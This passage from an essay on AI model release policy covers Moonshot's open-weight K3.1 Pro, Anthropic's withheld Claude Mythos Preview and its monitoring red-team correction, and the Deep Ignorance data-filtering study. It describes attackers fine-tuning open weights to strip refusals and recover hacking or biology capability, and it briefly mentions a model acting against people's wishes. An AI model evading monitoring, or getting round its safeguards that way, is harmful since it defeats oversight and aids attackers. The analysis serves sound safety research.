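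That would not break Moonshot's rule, which also counts closed models. The rule is loose because it lets Moonshot release more capability whenever a closed developer offers a more capable model, even though Moonshot's release would lack the closed model's monitoring.

The two scores also measure the model as Moonshot trained it. Somebody with the weights could train it further on security material and perhaps recover some of the lost 9.5 points. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss for this kind of recovery, and the same experiment on K3.1 Pro would have produced a third score, closer to that of the model a determined attacker would have.

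### Claude Mythos Preview: the findings published, the model withheld

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. Its skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws caused the most concern. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that public access would have given attackers usable flaws in every major operating system and browser. He contrasted this with GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back without knowing what harm to expect.

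Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations, including Amazon Web Services, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Many of the partners it added later were companies or non-profits that maintain code other organisations depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

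Everyone else could read about the model in its system card, a report on its abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that the card ran to 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it was not selling. It covered hacking tests and a broad assessment of whether the model behaved as its developers intended. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered the separate danger that the model itself might act against people's wishes. Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic added a list of corrections. One clarified that its red team had attacked only a key component of the system for monitoring the model, not the whole system, so readers could see that the first version had allowed a more reassuring interpretation.

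This is compatible with the norm of publishing harmful findings, which lets a developer withhold a model as long as it doesn't hide why. But readers of the card could not repeat the tests. Anthropic chose which partners could use the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and chose them more to repair their own software than to audit Anthropic's claims. The case is also weak evidence about whether companies will publish findings that embarrass them, because announcing that a model is too capable to sell also advertises it.

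Anthropic intended to release such models eventually. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, it wrote in a passage that Willison quoted, and it would try them on a less risky model. Willison thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got a version with some safeguards removed.

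The delay lasted about nine weeks, compared with nine months for GPT-2. OpenAI's delay ended when it published the weights, which it could not then take back. Anthropic kept the weights, so it can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model if people find a way to misuse it.

### Leaving dangerous biology out from the start

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on safeguards it controls, so it needs protection that survives further training by outsiders. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested whether leaving information about biological threats out of a model's training data makes that knowledge hard to add later.

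They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of them, they first used a series of automatic filters to remove documents relevant to biological threats from the training text. Then they attacked the filtered models by training them on that kind of document. The attacks lasted up to 10,000 steps, where one step is one adjustment of the weights, and used up to 300 million tokens, roughly the text of 2,000 long books.

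The filtered models resisted substantially throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, have mostly failed within a few dozen steps. By the researchers' measure, filtering held out more than ten times as well as the existing methods they compared it with, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

OpenAI's experience seems to contradict this but is compatible with it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and also cut the text from several biology datasets by about half. It had not made that cut for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. When Wallace and colleagues trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, so the halving had no visible effect. This is compatible with the earlier result because a model that would struggle to learn a fact no document mentions can still learn it from half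 as many documents.

A method that works against biological attacks may also do little against cyberattacks. Someone planning a biological attack needs particular facts, and a filter can look for documents that contain them. Hacking depends more on general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the model for its customers.

The experiment leaves two large doubts. A much more capable model might work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology left after filtering, and K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The study also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance by a search tool. Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's gains in biology came from removing its refusals and giving it a web browser, which an attacker can do with any open-weight model.

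### Why the removed documents may have to stay private

Suppose a developer filters its training data this way and then, for the sake of openness, publishes everything it collected, including the documents it removed. An attacker could retrain the model on the removed documents, which the filter would have separated from trillions of tokens of harmless text. The attacker could also let the model search the documents, without retraining it. Most of them may already be on the public web, but finding them is a large part of the work, and the developer would have done it for the attacker.

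So a norm for releasing weights may not suit data. With a good filter, a developer can publish the weights with less risk because the data it filtered out stays private. It can still publish the rest, which the model learned from, and an auditor could search that for toxic text, test questions or passwords as freely as in Olmo's training data.

Keeping the removed part private is hard if the developer started from a public source such as Common Crawl, because anyone could compare the source with the published dataset and list what was missing. A developer could also remove many harmless biology papers to hide which ones were dangerous, as LAION did with harmless links, but its model would then know less biology. Publishing the filter would also expose the removed material, because an attacker could run it and keep what it rejects.

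Keeping the filter secret would also prevent the kind of audit that exposed the bias in C4's filter. A filter for biological threats might delete useful material on vaccines or infections, and a doctor who relied on the model would not know why its answers were poor. Approved queries look like the best compromise for this kind of data. An auditor could ask how many papers on a common disease the filter had removed without receiving the papers, much as in EleutherAI and OpenMined's trial.

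By the same reasoning, a scientific archive could put a narrow class of biological data behind an application process, as medical researchers already do with sensitive patient records, and leave everything else open. Honest scientists would lose time applying, and somebody would have to decide which data counts as dangerous. A broad restriction would also slow research that protects people from disease. But any restriction has to come before publication, because the archive can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

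### Who gains when everyone has the weights

Restricted access leaves a lot of power with the developer. Anthropic decided whose software Mythos Preview would help repair first. Mowshowitz noted that in theory the company could have exploited the flaws itself. Anyone who distrusts one company, or the government that regulates it, has a reason to want capable models that nobody can take away.

Open weights also help defenders a developer would not have picked. A hospital or a small software firm was unlikely to qualify for Project Glasswing, and some organisations may not send confidential code to an outside company. Both groups can run an open-weight model on machines they control. Moonshot argued that such models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention.

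Outsiders can also test the model without asking Moonshot. The security company Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own servers and put it through three sets of hacking tests, described in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Moonshot could not choose the questions or edit the results. But running K3 is expensive. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory takes at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Both a small hospital and a small-time criminal would have to rent the computing.

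The main argument against release is that nobody can reverse it. Once people have copied the weights, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the developer can no longer limit who uses them, see what users do with them or repair a safeguard. A mistake in testing is therefore more serious with open weights, and the gpt-oss study shows that such a test contains many small uncertainties.

By late 2026 there was also evidence of harm. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacking largely to widely available hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable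 open models or illegal API resellers", quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

Illegal resellers sell access to hosted models, so keeping weights private did not keep every attacker out. The rise began before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, so that release cannot have started the rise, although it may add to it.

The NCSC found that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were not new, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The head of the agency said that AI was also helping defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the makers of Linux had fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, this favours openness only to the extent that people install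 the fixes. An automated attacker can try both a large company, which may install a fix within days, and a town council with an old server, which may never install it.

Governments may also restrict which model weights developers can release. In October 2026, AsiaOne reported, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. Its effect on models like K3.1 Pro would depend on whether officials count a general programming model as a tool for finding software flaws.
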